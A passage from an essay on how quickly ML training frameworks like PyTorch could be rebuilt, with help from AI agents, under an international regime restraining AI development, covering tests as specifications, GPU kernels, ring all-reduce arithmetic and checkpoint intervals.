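Both rewrites, like claw-code, imitated a finished program. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that this kind of work suits AI agents especially well, because the old program serves as the specification and tests can check whether the new one matches it. New software is harder because nobody knows in advance exactly what it should do.

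Bun's tests were unusually useful. They are written in TypeScript and check Bun's behaviour from outside, so they worked just as well on the Rust version. They make more than a million individual checks, but Sumner still found 19 faults after the change. Some came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, whereas the Rust compiler removes the similar-looking debug assertion from release builds, along with any code inside it that the program needed.

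A team rebuilding PyTorch after a total loss would have neither the code nor its tests, because both are in the same repository. Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* calls the code "the most faithful spec of the product", because it is what users deal with. Papers explain PyTorch's design but leave out thousands of small decisions, such as how to round a number, what to do when two tables have different shapes, or which starting values to give a layer. Scripts written for the old PyTorch would often fail on the new one or, worse, run and give slightly different results.

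The team would have some substitutes, though. Mathematics defines what most of a framework should compute, and programmers can check any gradient by changing a weight slightly, as in the example above. If the weights of published models survived, the team could load a model and see whether it still wrote sensible text, which would quickly reveal an error such as a wrong logarithm in the attention step. Programs like Bun have no such independent standard, since much of their behaviour is correct only because users have come to rely on it. A framework that trains models well may therefore be easier to rebuild from memory than most software of its size, if it doesn't have to match the old PyTorch in every detail.

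### Training on thousands of chips

The largest training runs need software that is much harder to rebuild, including fast routines for each chip. PyTorch's *KernelFalcon* reports that writing these routines remains a bottleneck because teams rarely have time to tune every operation for every table size, number format and generation of chip. It also reports that a system of AI agents produced correct routines for all 250 tasks in KernelBench, a standard test. Correct routines are not always fast, but together with VibeTensor's results, this suggests that AI could quickly recreate many of the fast routines, given the chips to measure speed on.

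The exchange that gives every chip the sum of all the gradients gets harder with the number of chips. A common method arranges the *n* chips in a ring and cuts each chip's table of gradients into *n* pieces. At every step, each chip passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers. After n − 1 steps each piece is complete on one chip, and another n − 1 steps carry the finished pieces to everyone. If the table has size *S*, each chip sends

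2 × (n − 1) × S ÷ n.

That is 1.5 *S* for four chips and almost 2 *S* for 6,144, so the data per chip grows by only about a third. But the number of steps rises from 6 to 12,286, and each step adds a small delay. Libraries such as NCCL therefore choose among several patterns according to how the machines are wired. VibeTensor includes an example of this kind of ring, but only for one generation of Nvidia chips.

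Large clusters also break down often. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 6,144 would have a failure about every seven hours. Training programs deal with this by regularly saving the weights to disk, and after a failure they restart from the last save. Saving too often wastes time and saving too rarely loses work. If a save takes *s* minutes, failures come every *M* minutes and the program saves every *T* minutes, the share of time lost is roughly

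s ÷ T + T ÷ (2M),

which is smallest when T = √(2sM). With a two-minute save and a failure every 430 minutes, the best interval is about 41 minutes, and the run loses roughly a tenth of its time. The formula is easy to write again. Detecting that one chip among thousands has stalled, or has begun to give wrong answers without stopping, takes much more experience.

The evidence on how many people a rebuild would need, and how long it would take, is indirect. Xu and colleagues say that frameworks have historically taken sizeable teams and many years. Hundreds of people work on a PyTorch release, but they support far more kinds of model and hardware than one laboratory needs. A company with AI agents and a few dozen engineers who had worked on the old software could probably train mid-sized models again within months. Matching the old efficiency on thousands of chips might take it a year or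 more, though VibeTensor, Bun and Copilot provide little evidence about that because none of them involved a large cluster.

A regime that monitored chips would also control the large-scale tests that rebuilding a framework requires. A secret group with 16 H100s could rebuild one for its own use, but it could not test whether the software worked on a cluster of 10,000 chips.

### If the regime also limits the AI that would do the work

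A restraint regime would probably restrict the most capable AI models, which are the ones that make rewriting software easy. The Pragmatic Engineer notes that the model Sumner used to rewrite Bun later became unavailable under American export controls. The controls came in the June order against Anthropic, about a month after the rewrite. Companies that run models on their own servers can also see what customers ask for and refuse requests to write training software.

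Models with published weights are harder to restrict, as Scher and colleagues concede in their draft treaty. Running a finished model still takes software, but only for the forward calculations, not for gradients. A programmer who had saved the weights could probably write a plain program for this in under a thousand lines. It would be slow at first, but the model could then help write a faster version. To prevent this, a regime would have to target saved weights as well as saved software.

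Even if a regime removed every useful AI model, programmers would only be back to working as people did when they wrote Theano, PyTorch and Megatron-LM. Sumner estimates that the job that took 11 days with AI would have taken three people a year. A similar delay in rebuilding a framework would help a regime that needed time, but it would help only once, and much of the delay would disappear if a single old copy turned up.
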